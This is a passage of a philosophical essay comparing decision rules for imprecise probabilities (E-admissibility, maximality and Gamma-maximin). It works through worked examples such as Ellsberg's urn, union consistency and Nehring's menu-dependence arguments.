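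These arguments support unanimity as a standard for *preferring* one option to another, but they do not show that a person may choose an option whenever they prefer no other option to it. Levi could agree that someone with the 0.25 to 0.75 credal set prefers neither $f$ nor $g$ to the sure 0.4, and still forbid choosing the 0.4 because it is not best under any probability. Mogensen lists this as the first drawback of maximality, so he needs some reason to think E-admissibility is no better.

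One of his reasons concerns aversion to unknown odds. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability supports both preferences, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires the opposite. Mogensen infers that E-admissibility forbids this pattern and maximality permits it.

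That inference seems mistaken. The two choices come from separate two-option menus, where E-admissibility and maximality always agree. E-admissibility permits the bet on red because black may be less likely than red, and it permits the bet on "black or yellow" because black may be more likely. It does not require the same probability for both choices. An example needs at least three options to separate the rules, as when the sure 0.4 is available alongside $f$ and $g$. Of the two rules, only maximality then lets a person avoid the unknown odds by taking the sure 0.4.

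Mogensen's other reason does favour maximality over E-admissibility. He suggests that a person's preference between two options should not depend on what else is available. Maximality meets this condition by definition. Fixed preferences between pairs cannot produce the verdicts of E-admissibility, which permits $h$ when the only alternative is $f$ and when the only alternative is $g$, but not when both are available.

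### Union consistency

Bradley uses this feature of E-admissibility to argue against it. *Union consistency* requires that if a rule permits an option from each of two menus, it also permits that option from the combined menu. If a diner would choose steak over fish and over chicken, then steak should be acceptable when all three are on the menu.

His example uses a coin whose probability of heads, $x$, could be anything from 0 to 1:

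| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l$ | 10 | −5 | $15x - 5$ |
| $m$ | −5 | 10 | $10 - 15x$ |
| $n$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against $l$ alone, $n$ is best if $x$ is at most 1/3. Against $m$ alone, $n$ is best if $x$ is at least 2/3. E-admissibility therefore permits $n$ on both of these menus. When all three options are available, $n$ is best only if $x$ is both at most 1/3 and at least 2/3, which is impossible, so E-admissibility rejects it.

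Maximality can't produce this pattern, because it compares an option with one rival at a time. If no rival on the first or second menu beats $n$ under every probability, then no rival on the combined menu does.

A defender of E-admissibility can reply that $n$ should be rejected from the larger menu because that menu contains both $l$ and $m$. The reason for taking $n$ over $l$ was that heads might be improbable, but if $x$ is below 1/3, $m$ is worth more than 5. The reason for taking $n$ over $m$ was that heads might be probable, but if $x$ is above 2/3, $l$ is worth more than 5. So at each probability that made $n$ the better choice on a smaller menu, another option is better on the larger one. Whatever $x$ is, either $l$ or $m$ is worth at least 2.5, and a fair coin toss between them, if available, would always be worth exactly 2.5.

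Given this reply, the diner is a poor analogy. A diner who ranks steak above both fish and chicken ranks it best of the three. But a person who is permitted to choose $n$ over $l$ has not ranked $n$ above $l$, so there is no ranking to carry over to the larger menu.

Still, the person has to choose a particular option, not "whichever of $l$ and $m$ is better", and either $l$ or $m$ could have an expected utility as low as −5. Jesse Clifton, who has worked with DiGiovanni on these questions, similarly calls being best under some probability a very thin form of support, because the same option may look terrible under others (comments in Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

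Bradley's paper also contains a rule for which enlarging the menu has the opposite effect. The rule defines an option's *regret* as the largest amount by which its expected utility could fall short of the best available, and selects the option with the smallest regret. When only $l$ and $n$ are available, $l$ has a regret of 5 and $n$ has a regret of 10, so the rule selects $l$. For the same reason, it selects $m$ over $n$. When all three are available, $l$ and $m$ each have a regret of 15 and $n$ still has a regret of 10, so it selects $n$. The rule violates both union consistency and contraction consistency, but a cautious person may find the reasoning behind it intelligible. So it is not obvious that adding $m$ to the menu should count against $n$.

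Union consistency is also problematic as independent evidence for maximality. Maximality and E-admissibility both satisfy contraction consistency, so an option that either rule permits from a menu is also permissible against each rival alone. Union consistency adds the converse, that an option permissible against each rival alone is permissible against all of them together. Anyone who accepts both conditions therefore accepts that choices from pairs determine all other choices. To obtain maximality, De Bock adds this claim about pairs as an axiom to his basic conditions; to obtain E-admissibility, he adds mixing instead.

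Any rule that satisfies the two conditions Bradley finds intuitive is determined by pairwise comparisons, although he says that this property does not make a rule more rational. The disagreement is over union consistency's assumption that two rivals cannot together defeat an option that neither defeats alone. Levi's theory implies that they can.

### Does maximality permit too much?

Bradley does not think that maximality is the whole truth about rational choice, because it permits some options that look foolish. Return to the coin of unknown bias, with one bet that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads and a second that pays 1 if the next ten tosses all do. Now add a small sure bonus, $\varepsilon$, to the second bet. If the coin has bias $x$, their expected utilities are

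$$x \qquad \text{and} \qquad x^{10} + \varepsilon$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. For a fair coin, the first bet is worth 0.5 and the second about 0.011. The first bet is better for every bias from just over 0.01 to almost 0.999, and its lead peaks at almost 0.69 when the bias is about 0.77. But the second bet is worth 0.01 more if the coin never lands heads (0.01 against 0) or always lands heads (1.01 against 1). The credal set includes these extremes, so the first bet does not have higher expected utility under every probability in the set, and maximality permits the second. Bradley calls the second bet "almost dominated" and thinks a good rule would exclude it.

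This example gives no reason to switch to E-admissibility. The ten-toss bet maximizes expectation under a probability function on which the coin is certain to land tails, so E-admissibility permits it too. Gamma-maximin does worse by Bradley's standard. It requires the ten-toss bet, which has a lower expectation of 0.01, compared with 0 for the single toss. The regret rule does exclude the ten-toss bet, because its maximum regret is almost 0.69, compared with 0.01 for the single toss.

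The example also depends on a very wide credal set. If the person can rule out biases below 0.05 and above 0.95, the one-toss bet is better under every remaining probability, and all three rules reject the ten-toss bet. Someone who finds taking the ten-toss bet absurd may simply doubt that anyone should take the possibility of a coin that never lands heads so seriously.

In *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a discussion that DiGiovanni started in 2024, one participant raised a broader objection about large practical decisions, that almost everything becomes permissible if the credal set is wide enough to make a real difference. Mogensen's choice between charities is a good example, but it again has only two options, so E-admissibility also permits both donations. The permissiveness comes from the width of the set, so switching from one rule to the other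 doesn't remove it.

On larger menus maximality can permit more options than E-admissibility, and DiGiovanni accepts that it gives very little guidance to someone who cares impartially about all the consequences of their actions. DiGiovanni attributes this to the breadth of that aim, because the rule gives sensible answers for more modest ones. For someone trying to avoid injury, maximality forbids wandering blindly in the road, because every plausible probability function makes the pavement safer. And when consequences leave several options open, a person can choose among them for other reasons, such as a duty to oppose an ongoing atrocity. DiGiovanni denies that such a choice reveals a precise probability that the person had all along.

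This answer is reasonable, but it does not favour maximality in particular. A person who follows E-admissibility can use other reasons in the same way, after excluding more options.

Some complaints about permissiveness also rest on a misunderstanding of the rule. Maximality can rank two options even when the ranges of their expected utilities overlap. A participant in the discussion thread for *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, which the Effective Altruism Forum held in August 2026 to debate DiGiovanni's work, complained that it could not, and another participant corrected them. Suppose the probability $x$ of some event is between 0.25 and 0.75, and compare two options worth $10x$ and $10x - 1$. Their ranges, 2.5 to 7.5 and 1.5 to 6.5, overlap, but the first option is better by 1 whatever $x$ is, so maximality rejects the second. If the second option were worth $9 - 10x$ instead, its range would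 be the same, but it would be better than the first for any $x$ below 0.45, so maximality would permit both. Maximality therefore depends on how the options' expected utilities vary together, which their ranges don't show.

### Ties and incomparability

Another criticism is that maximality wastes the information in a credal set. According to this argument, if someone's probability for an event is an interval that includes 1/2, maximality treats an even bet on the event just as it would if the probability were exactly 1/2.

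The verdicts do agree on that one bet. Suppose it pays 1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, so its expected utility is $2x - 1$, and the alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0. If $x$ is exactly 0.5, the bet is also worth 0. If $x$ can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, the bet is worth between −0.1 and 0.3. Maximality permits either option in both cases.

But the agreement disappears when the payoffs change slightly. Add a bonus to the bet, which the person receives whatever happens:

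| Bonus | Probability exactly 0.5 | Probability from 0.45 to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | either |
| 0.01 | must bet | either |
| 0.11 | must bet | must bet |
| −0.01 | must not bet | either |
| −0.31 | must not bet | must not bet |

With a precise probability of 0.5 the options are tied and any bonus breaks the tie, but with the interval they are incomparable, and only a bonus greater than 0.1 makes one preferable to the other. DiGiovanni calls this "insensitivity to mild sweetening" and considers it a practical sign of suspended judgment. Similarly, a person who cannot tell whether a policy such as pausing AI development would do more good than harm need not favor either side after a small piece of new evidence.

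The table also shows that maximality takes account of where the interval lies. A bonus of more than 0.1 makes the bet obligatory, but only a penalty of more than 0.3 rules it out. For an interval from 0.35 to 0.55, the bonus would have to exceed 0.3 and the penalty 0.1. The critics are right that, with two states, only the endpoints of the interval matter. But the endpoints are enough for comparing expected utilities, because a difference that is positive at both is positive everywhere in between.

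### Outliers, trimming and midpoints

The most serious objection in the 2026 debate was that a single, barely plausible probability function can block a preference that holds under every other function. In a convex set, some averages of the outlier with other functions also go against the preference, but none more strongly than the outlier itself. Suppose that an option's expected value, relative to doing nothing, ranges from −0.01 to 100 across the set. Maximality permits doing nothing. Very weak evidence that raises the lower figure to 0.01 makes the option obligatory, whereas doing nothing remains permissible after strong evidence that raises only the upper figure, to 1,000.

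E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin face the same objection. Doing nothing is best under the probability function that makes the option worth −0.01, so E-admissibility also permits doing nothing. Gamma-maximin requires doing nothing, because a lower expectation of −0.01 is worse than 0. When the lower expectation rises to 0.01, all three rules require the option. The objection is therefore an argument for considering rules other than these three.

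This objection has particular force against DiGiovanni, who admits that the boundary of a credal set is vague. Someone who represents their uncertainty by the interval from 0.45 to 0.65 may have no good reason to include 0.45 and leave out 0.42. DiGiovanni replies that an interval with somewhat arbitrary ends is still less arbitrary than a single number. But under maximality, a choice can depend entirely on where the interval ends. An even bet with a bonus of 0.12 is obligatory if the lower end is 0.45, but optional if it is 0.42.

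One proposal from the debate was to trim the set, so that a person prefers one option to another if it is better under every function except those in a small margin near the boundary. But the size of the margin is arbitrary too, as the entrant who proposed trimming conceded. Trimming 0.02 from each end of the interval from 0.45 to 0.65 gives the same preferences as applying maximality to the interval from 0.47 to 0.63, so the sudden change still occurs, but at 0.47. With many states, the person also needs a way to decide which functions lie near the boundary and how much of the set to remove.

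Trimming is better justified if some functions in the set are less plausible than others. But then the set alone does not fully describe the person's beliefs, because it only specifies which functions are included. A rule that takes degrees of plausibility into account needs a richer description of those beliefs.

Magnus Vinding, whose essay shared second place in the competition held alongside the debate, proposed replacing all-or-nothing preference with degrees. According to Aldred and Tremlett, his illustrative formula takes the midpoint between each option's lower and upper expectation, and divides the difference between two options' midpoints by the sum of half the width of each range:

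$$\frac{\text{midpoint}(f) - \text{midpoint}(g)}{\text{half-width}(f) + \text{half-width}(g)}$$

This gives about 0.9998 for the option worth between −0.01 and 100, compared with doing nothing. A value of 1 would mean that the two ranges only just touch. Raising the lower figure to 0.01 hardly changes the result, so it no longer jumps suddenly.

With two states, however, ranking options by their midpoints is the same as maximizing expected utility with the middle probability. If the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.65, a person who suspended judgment because no single probability seemed justified would still choose as if the probability were 0.55.

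With three or more states this equivalence breaks down, and a different problem appears. Clifton, who was one of the competition's judges, objects that midpoints violate independence, in the sense that adding the same consequences to both options can reverse their order. Suppose the credal set contains every probability function over three states, so that an option's lower and upper expectations are its worst and best payoffs. Then add to both options a loss of 3 in the first state:

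| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $s$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $r$ with the loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $s$ with the loss | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Before the loss, $r$ has the higher midpoint. Afterwards $s$ does, although the loss is the same for both and so leaves the difference between them in each state unchanged. Maximality permits both options in both cases. A supporter of midpoints could answer that options should be judged by the range of total value each might have, and that the loss affects the two ranges differently. But that is hard to accept if the aim is to say which option is better, since the person will suffer the loss in state 1 whichever one they choose.

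Clifton suggests taking the midpoint of the *difference* between two options instead, so that anything added to both cancels out. Clifton notes that preferences can then form a cycle. With the same credal set, suppose three options have payoffs (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) in the three states. The first minus the second is (2, −1, −1). Its expected value ranges from −1 to 2, with a midpoint of 0.5, so the first is better than the second. By the same calculation, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the first.

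The judges, who also included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, thought the essays promising but did not change their minds much. Mogensen accepted that the objections about outliers and small updates were important, but he was unsure how to understand degrees of preference, because maximality is supposed to answer a yes-or-no question about whether to prefer one option to another. Clifton doubted that degrees would help much in practice. If the boundaries of the credal set are very vague, a person may not even be able to tell whether one option's midpoint is higher than another's.

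## The case for Gamma-maximin

Gamma-maximin's most obvious attraction is that it ranks all the options and usually selects one, whereas E-admissibility and maximality often permit several. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe minimax, the same rule stated in terms of losses, as perhaps the best-studied and most commonly used criterion for choosing with a set of probabilities.

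The score also comes with a guarantee. If Gamma-maximin selects $f$, then for every probability $p$ in the credal set and every rival $g$,

$$E_p(f) \ge \underline{E}(f) \ge \underline{E}(g)$$

So the expected utility of $f$ never falls below a certain floor, and no other option on the menu has a higher one. On the earlier menu, the sure 0.4 has a floor of 0.4, while the two bets that E-admissibility permits have floors of 0.25. Each bet is best under some probability, but this matters little to someone with no reason to rely on that probability. The floor applies only to expected utility, so an option with a high floor can still turn out badly.

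### Evidence and caution

Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, defend a version of the rule that accounts for the quality of a person's evidence. Their tennis spectator also considers a second match, between two players she knows well and thinks are equally good. Suppose she can pay 0.45 for a bet on either match that returns 1 if the first player wins. The first player's probability of winning is 0.5 in the match she knows about, so that bet is worth 0.05 more than its price. In the match where she has heard only that one player is far better, the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so the bet could be worth 0.35 less than its price. Under Gamma-maximin, she should buy the first bet and refuse the second. If she used a probability of 0.5 for both matches, she would buy both bets.

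Under Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule, the spectator first judges how reliable each probability function is, given her evidence, and discards those below a threshold. She then chooses the option with the highest lower expectation across the remaining functions. If all the functions are equally reliable, this is ordinary Gamma-maximin. A higher threshold leaves a smaller set, which can raise the options' lower expectations but never reduce them. However, she is also more likely to discard a function she should have kept.

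The first step offers an answer to the objection about outliers. If an option is worth between −0.01 and 100, and only a very unreliable function gives the lower figure, the spectator can discard that function and take the option. Unlike simple trimming, this gives her a reason for discarding it. But she still has to set a threshold for reliability, and her choice may depend on exactly where she sets it. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, later defended maximizing the lowest expected utility against the philosopher Adam Elga, who argues that rationality demands precise probabilities.

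### The Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms

A different defence starts from preferences and derives the credal set from them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper behind their 1989 article, consider options that yield a lottery with known odds in each state. A *constant* option yields the same lottery in every state. They impose six axioms:

- **Weak order:** the person can compare any two options, and their preferences are transitive.
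- **Certainty-independence:** mixing two options with the same constant option, at the same odds, does not change which of the two the person prefers.
- **Continuity:** if $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Monotonicity:** if one option is at least as good as another in every state, it is at least as good overall.
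- **Uncertainty aversion:** if the person is indifferent between two options, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the person is not indifferent between all options.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when they rank options by their lower expectations, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities. The sixth axiom makes the set unique.

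Certainty-independence is their replacement for the full independence axiom, which allows mixing with any option at all. Lower expectations satisfy the weaker axiom because a constant utility $k$ contributes the same amount under every probability:

$$\underline{E}(\alpha f + (1-\alpha)k) = \alpha\,\underline{E}(f) + (1-\alpha)k$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler find the weaker axiom more appealing partly because a mixture with a constant is easier to picture, so a person is less likely to reverse their preference. They also think full independence ignores *hedging*, in which one option does well under the probabilities that are bad for another.

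Uncertainty aversion makes hedging valuable. For example, a fair coin toss between the two bets from the earlier menu has a floor of 0.5, twice that of either bet. In general, a mixture's floor is at least the weighted average of the two options' floors, and it can be higher because the probability that is worst for one option may not be worst for the other.

The proof builds the set of probabilities from the person's preferences. The axioms yield a utility function for lotteries, and an option's value is the utility of a constant option that the person considers equally good. Certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion restrict how these values behave under mixing. The restrictions ensure that, for each option, there is a probability function under which that option's expected utility equals its value and every other option's expected utility is at least that other option's value. The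 credal set consists of all such functions, with their averages and limits, and an option's value is its lowest expected utility across that set.

The theorem strongly supports Gamma-maximin for anyone who already accepts that they should be able to rank all the options. Someone who prefers one option to another only when it has higher expected utility under every probability in the set rejects the first axiom, so the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

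Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, doubts that the derived set must represent what the person believes, citing a result by Marciano Siniscalchi about rules that take a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected utilities. For example, suppose there are two states, and someone admits every probability from 0 to 1 and gives three quarters of the weight to the lowest expected utility and one quarter to the highest. They rank all options as Gamma-maximin does with the interval from 0.25 to 0.75.

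### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known evidence that people care about hedging in this way comes from a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow".

Let a winning bet have utility 1 and a losing bet utility 0. The probability of red is 1/3. The probability of black, $b$, can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is $2/3 - b$.

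| Bet | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | $b$ | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $1-b$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Gamma-maximin requires both common choices, since 1/3 is greater than 0 and 2/3 is greater than 1/3. The rule requires them whenever the credal set contains one value of $b$ below 1/3 and another above it, so ignorance about the urn need not be this extreme.

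No single probability makes both choices strictly best, because the first requires $b$ to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 both choices are ties, so a person with that probability could choose this way but would not give up any utility to do so. A person who uses Gamma-maximin with the full range of $b$ would give up almost 1/3 of a unit of utility to make each choice.

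E-admissibility and maximality permit the common pattern, but they equally permit the reverse, choosing black and then "red or yellow", which means taking the unknown odds both times. So of the three rules, only Gamma-maximin explains why someone would insist on the known odds both times.

Gamma-maximin has less of this advantage over Levi's full theory. Both bets are E-admissible in each choice, so a person who at the second stage measures security by the lowest expected utility will choose red and then "black or yellow". The urn therefore gives a reason to care about lower expectations, but it does not show that they should count before options that are not E-admissible have been ruled out.

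How common these choices are doesn't settle whether they are rational. According to Nehring, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that theories of aversion to unknown odds have failed to explain the choices as rational responses to uncertainty. A theory can avoid calling the choices irrational just by permitting them.

### A robust Bayesian argument

Gamma-maximin is also a standard rule in robust Bayesian statistics, where the aim is to find decisions that perform well across a class of priors. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) prove a result in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* that defenders of the approach can use, although the paper neither advocates nor criticizes it.

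Let $L(p,a)$ be the expected loss from action $a$ under probability $p$. Grünwald and Dawid define the *generalized entropy* of $p$ as the smallest expected loss that anyone who used $p$ could achieve:

$$H(p) = \min_a L(p,a)$$

A probability has high entropy, in the sense used here, when even the best action under it has a high expected loss. For a convex credal set and under certain regularity conditions, the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss is also a best action under the member of the set with the greatest entropy.

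For example, a forecaster might have to announce a probability $q$ of rain and suffer a loss of $-\ln q$ if it rains and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it does not. If the credal set runs from 0.6 to 0.9, the member with the greatest entropy is 0.6, because it is closest to 0.5. If the forecaster announces 0.6, the expected loss is at most 0.67. Announcing the midpoint, 0.75, would give an expected loss of about 0.73 if the probability were 0.6.

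This partly answers the objection that Gamma-maximin just assumes the worst. The forecaster acts like someone who maximizes expected utility with the prior that leaves the most uncertainty for the decision at hand. But that prior depends on the losses as well as the evidence, so it is not a fixed belief the forecaster can use in every decision. The result also requires a suitable menu, such as one where the forecaster can announce any probability or one that includes all mixtures. It does not apply to the earlier menu of three options, where Gamma-maximin requires choosing the sure 0.4 even though no single probability makes that option best.

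### Options that are never better

Gamma-maximin ranks options only by their lowest expected utility, so it can rank two options equally even though one is never worse and usually better. Bradley describes two such bets on a coin of unknown bias, one on heads in the next toss and the other on heads in all of the next ten. Both have a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 1, but the single-toss bet is better whenever the chance of heads is strictly between 0 and 1. Averaging the lowest and highest expectations does not help, because no rule that scores options only by these two numbers can distinguish the bets.

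One repair is to exclude dominated options before applying the rule, as Troffaes does in his definition of Gamma-maximin. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This excludes the ten-toss bet, because anyone who wins it would also have won the single-toss bet.

But an option can be worse in expectation without being worse state by state. Suppose the probability of the first of two states is between 0.25 and 0.75. One bet pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another pays 0.625 and 0.125. Both have a minimum expected payoff of 0.25, and the first is better under every probability above 0.25. Troffaes's test keeps both bets because the second pays more in the second state. Bradley considers a stronger test that compares expected utilities under every probability in the set, which removes the second bet.

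Nehring gives a version of the rule that needs no separate test. When the set has finitely many corners, this version compares two options only at the corners where their expected utilities differ. Here the corners are 0.25 and 0.75. The bets tie at 0.25, so the rule compares them only at 0.75, where the first is worth 0.75 and the second 0.5.

These repairs deal only with exact ties, which are the easy part of the problem. Gamma-maximin still requires taking the ten-toss bet when the small sure bonus described earlier is added. Ruling out a coin that almost never lands heads avoids this result, but it also excludes the case of complete ignorance, where a rule for imprecise probabilities ought to be useful.

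### Definite advice from little evidence

Troffaes points out that E-admissibility and maximality permit fewer options, or at least no new ones, as the credal set narrows. Gamma-maximin usually names one option even when the person knows nothing, and new evidence can make it switch to an option it previously rejected. The earlier menu, with bets $f$ and $g$ on opposite states and a sure 0.4 from $h$, shows the difference:

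| Probability of the first state | E-admissibility | Maximality | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $f$, $g$ | $f$, $g$, $h$ | $h$ |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | $f$, $g$ | $f$, $g$, $h$ | $h$ |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | $f$, $g$ | $f$, $g$ | $f$, $g$ |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | $f$ | $f$ | $f$ |

Someone who thinks a rule should give less definite advice when the evidence is weaker will find the advice in the first row suspiciously definite. Defenders can answer that the person choosing has to do something, and that ignorance still affects the advice by making $f$ and $g$ look risky and the sure payment attractive. Once the person learns that both states are about equally probable, the protection costs more than it is worth, and giving it up is as reasonable as dropping insurance on learning that the danger is smaller.

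However, the rule's caution can mean forgoing large expected gains. Suppose the probability that an economy will grow is between 0.4 and 0.8. A project yields a utility of 10 if it grows and −8 if it does not, and refusing the project yields 0. Gamma-maximin rejects the project because its expected utility is −0.8 at a probability of 0.4, even though its expected utility is positive at every probability above 4/9 and reaches 6.4 at 0.8.

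People often call this pessimism or even paranoia. Nehring thinks that is unfair, because the person does not believe the worst probability and still suspends judgment about the whole set. He objects instead to the choices the rule leads to. If every option on a menu does at least as well when the economy grows as when it does not, Gamma-maximin evaluates them all at the lowest probability of growth. The choice from such a menu does have a rationalizing prior, but it is always the same extreme one, and the rest of the credal set has no influence. Nehring finds this one-sided for a rule meant to handle several reasonable probabilities.

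### Independence and hedging

Bradley also objects that Gamma-maximin violates independence, as in the earlier mixtures of $f$ and $h$ with $g$. His example uses a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Option $c$ pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, while $d$ pays 2 on heads and 8 on tails. He then mixes each option half and half with a bet that pays nothing on heads and 6 on tails, using a fair die to decide which one the person gets.

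| Option | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $d$ | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| $c$ mixed with the bet | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| $d$ mixed with the bet | 1 | 7 | 1 |

(Bradley's paper prints 4 for the last payoff on tails, where the arithmetic gives 7. The lower expectation is 1 either way.)

Gamma-maximin requires $d$ when the choice is between $c$ and $d$ alone, but $c$ when each is part of a mixture. The choice between them affects the outcome only if the die selects that part of the mixture, and then the person faces the same two options as before. Any single probability ranks the two mixtures in the same order as $c$ and $d$ alone, with $c$ better if the probability of heads is above 0.5 and $d$ better if it is below. Removing options that are worse under every probability doesn't prevent the reversal, because neither $c$ nor $d$ is worse under every probability.

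The defence is that the extra bet hedges option $c$ but not option $d$. Option $c$ does well on heads and the bet does well on tails, so combining them reduces the person's exposure to the coin's unknown bias. Option $d$ already does well on tails, so adding the bet increases that exposure. A sure payment of 3 in place of the bet would hedge neither option, and certainty-independence guarantees that the rule would still choose $d$, with a floor of 2.5 against 1.5 for $c$.

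This explains the reversal but less clearly justifies it. The person never receives both $c$ and the extra bet. If the die selects $c$, they get 10 or nothing, just as they would have without the mixture. The hedge protects the expected utility calculated before the die lands, but disappears afterwards. Bradley notes that over a series of choices, people who violate independence will even pay to avoid free information.

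Nehring raises the related problem that someone who accepts independence when all the odds are known needs a reason to abandon it when some are unknown. The obvious reason is that their evidence does not support a single probability, but incomplete preferences can already represent that. A defender of Gamma-maximin needs to show that hedging is valuable in itself, which the axiom of uncertainty aversion only assumes.

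### Should the choice depend on the menu?

Gamma-maximin gives each option the same score on every menu, which seems an advantage over Levi's two-stage theory. Nehring argues that this stability is a mistake. He begins with a version of Pascal's wager in which many gods might exist, each rewarding only their own followers:

| Way of life | The god of this faith exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
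|---|---|---|---|
| A particular faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Secular | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Suppose there are more than 20 faiths and the person has no idea which god exists, if any. Nothing favours one faith over another, so even if the large possible reward tempts them, they have no more reason to pick a particular faith than to pick one at random. With $m$ faiths, a random choice has expected utility $-11 + 20/m$ if some god exists, which is less than the −10 from a secular life. It is also worse than a secular life if no god exists. Nehring therefore concludes that the person should choose a secular life.

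This argument depends on all the faiths being available. If a government bans every faith but one, the person can't choose among them at random, and the argument for a secular life no longer applies. Gamma-maximin recommends a secular life whether or not the other faiths are banned, because −10 is greater than −11.

Nehring then derives a conflict. Suppose a person knows nothing about which of three states is the actual one and can choose mixtures of the options on each menu. The first menu contains a sure payoff of 0 and three bets that pay (3, −2, −2), (−2, 3, −2) and (−2, −2, 3) across the states. The bets are symmetrical, and an even mixture of them pays −1/3 in every state, so the person should choose the sure 0.

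The second menu contains the sure 0, the bet (3, −2, −2) and a larger bet that pays (5, −5, −5). To see what to choose, subtract the payoffs of (3, −2, −2) from every option:

| Original option | After subtraction |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (−3, 2, 2) |
| (3, −2, −2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (5, −5, −5) | (2, −3, −3) |

The second and third states now always have the same payoffs, so they can count as one state. The top and bottom options are then mirror images, and an even mixture of them pays −0.5 in every state. By the same reasoning, the person should choose the middle option, which is the original bet (3, −2, −2). They therefore choose the sure 0 over this bet on the first menu but the bet over the sure 0 on the second. A person using Gamma-maximin would choose the sure 0 on both menus.

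A defender can block the argument by rejecting the subtraction, which relies on independence. But it is awkward that Gamma-maximin chooses the top option before the subtraction and the middle one after it, since the subtraction changes every option by the same payoffs. The argument also relies on total ignorance, which lets the person treat three states as symmetrical on one menu and merge two of them on the other. Someone with even modest evidence about the states may not be able to do both.

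Nehring explains the dependence on the menu by separating two judgments. The first is whether one option is better than another, which should not depend on what else is available. When such judgments don't settle the choice, the person can still ask which option has the most balanced support from the probabilities they take seriously, and the answer may depend on the alternatives. He regards Gamma-maximin as "semi-rational" because it results from treating this second judgment as if it were about which option is better.

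He also proves a result that helps defenders of the rule. Under total ignorance, maximin with the tie-breaking procedure described above is the only rule that chooses consistently across menus, respects weak dominance, favours hedging and does not depend on how one labels or divides the states. So someone who insists on consistency across menus and accepts the other conditions cannot adopt a less cautious rule.

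Nehring's preferred alternative also has a surprising consequence. When a menu consists of two incomparable options and their mixtures, it recommends a fair coin toss between the two, however much more one might gain than the other. In a wager with only one possible god, faith might yield 9 if God exists and −1 if not, and a secular life −10 or 0. If the probability that God exists could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, the rule recommends tossing a coin. Nehring replies that a person who finds the higher stakes decisive can reflect that by narrowing their credal set. If every probability of God's existence in the narrowed set is at least 0.05, a religious life is at least as good as a secular one under all of them.

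## Whether a choice must be best under some single probability

All three rules reject an option if a single rival is better under every probability in the credal set. They disagree about options such as the sure 2.35 on Troffaes's menu of six, which no single rival beats throughout the set but which no probability in the set makes best. The main argument against choosing such an option is that a mixture of its rivals does beat it throughout the set. The mathematics is beyond dispute, but it is less clear why someone should accept the argument if they cannot choose the mixture, or if they have it only until the chance device picks one of the rivals.

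### A mixture that beats the sure payment

In Troffaes's example, the probability of heads, $q$, lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Gamma-maximin selects option 5, which pays 2.35 for certain. Maximality also permits option 5, but E-admissibility rejects it. The relevant alternatives are option 2, which pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, and option 3, which pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails.

Suppose a chance device gives the chooser option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8. This mixture has expected utility $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ if the coin lands heads and $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.4$ if it lands tails.

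| Probability of heads | Option 2 | Option 3 | 20/80 mixture | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 2.88 | 2.28 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 2.70 | 2.40 | 2.35 |

A mixture that picks option 2 with any probability between about 0.12 and 0.23, and option 3 otherwise, beats option 5 at every $q$ in the range. Troffaes concludes that perhaps option 5 should not count as optimal.

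### Why such a mixture always exists

Suppose the menu is finite, the credal set $K$ is closed and convex, and $f$ does not maximize expected utility on the menu under any probability in $K$. Then some mixture of the E-admissible options has higher expected utility than $f$ under every probability in $K$.

The proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Call the E-admissible options $g_1, \dots, g_n$, and let a mixture give $g_i$ with probability $\lambda_i$, where the device's odds do not depend on the state. The mixture's advantage over $f$ under $p$ is

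$$D(\lambda, p) = \sum_{i} \lambda_i \,[E_p(g_i) - E_p(f)]$$

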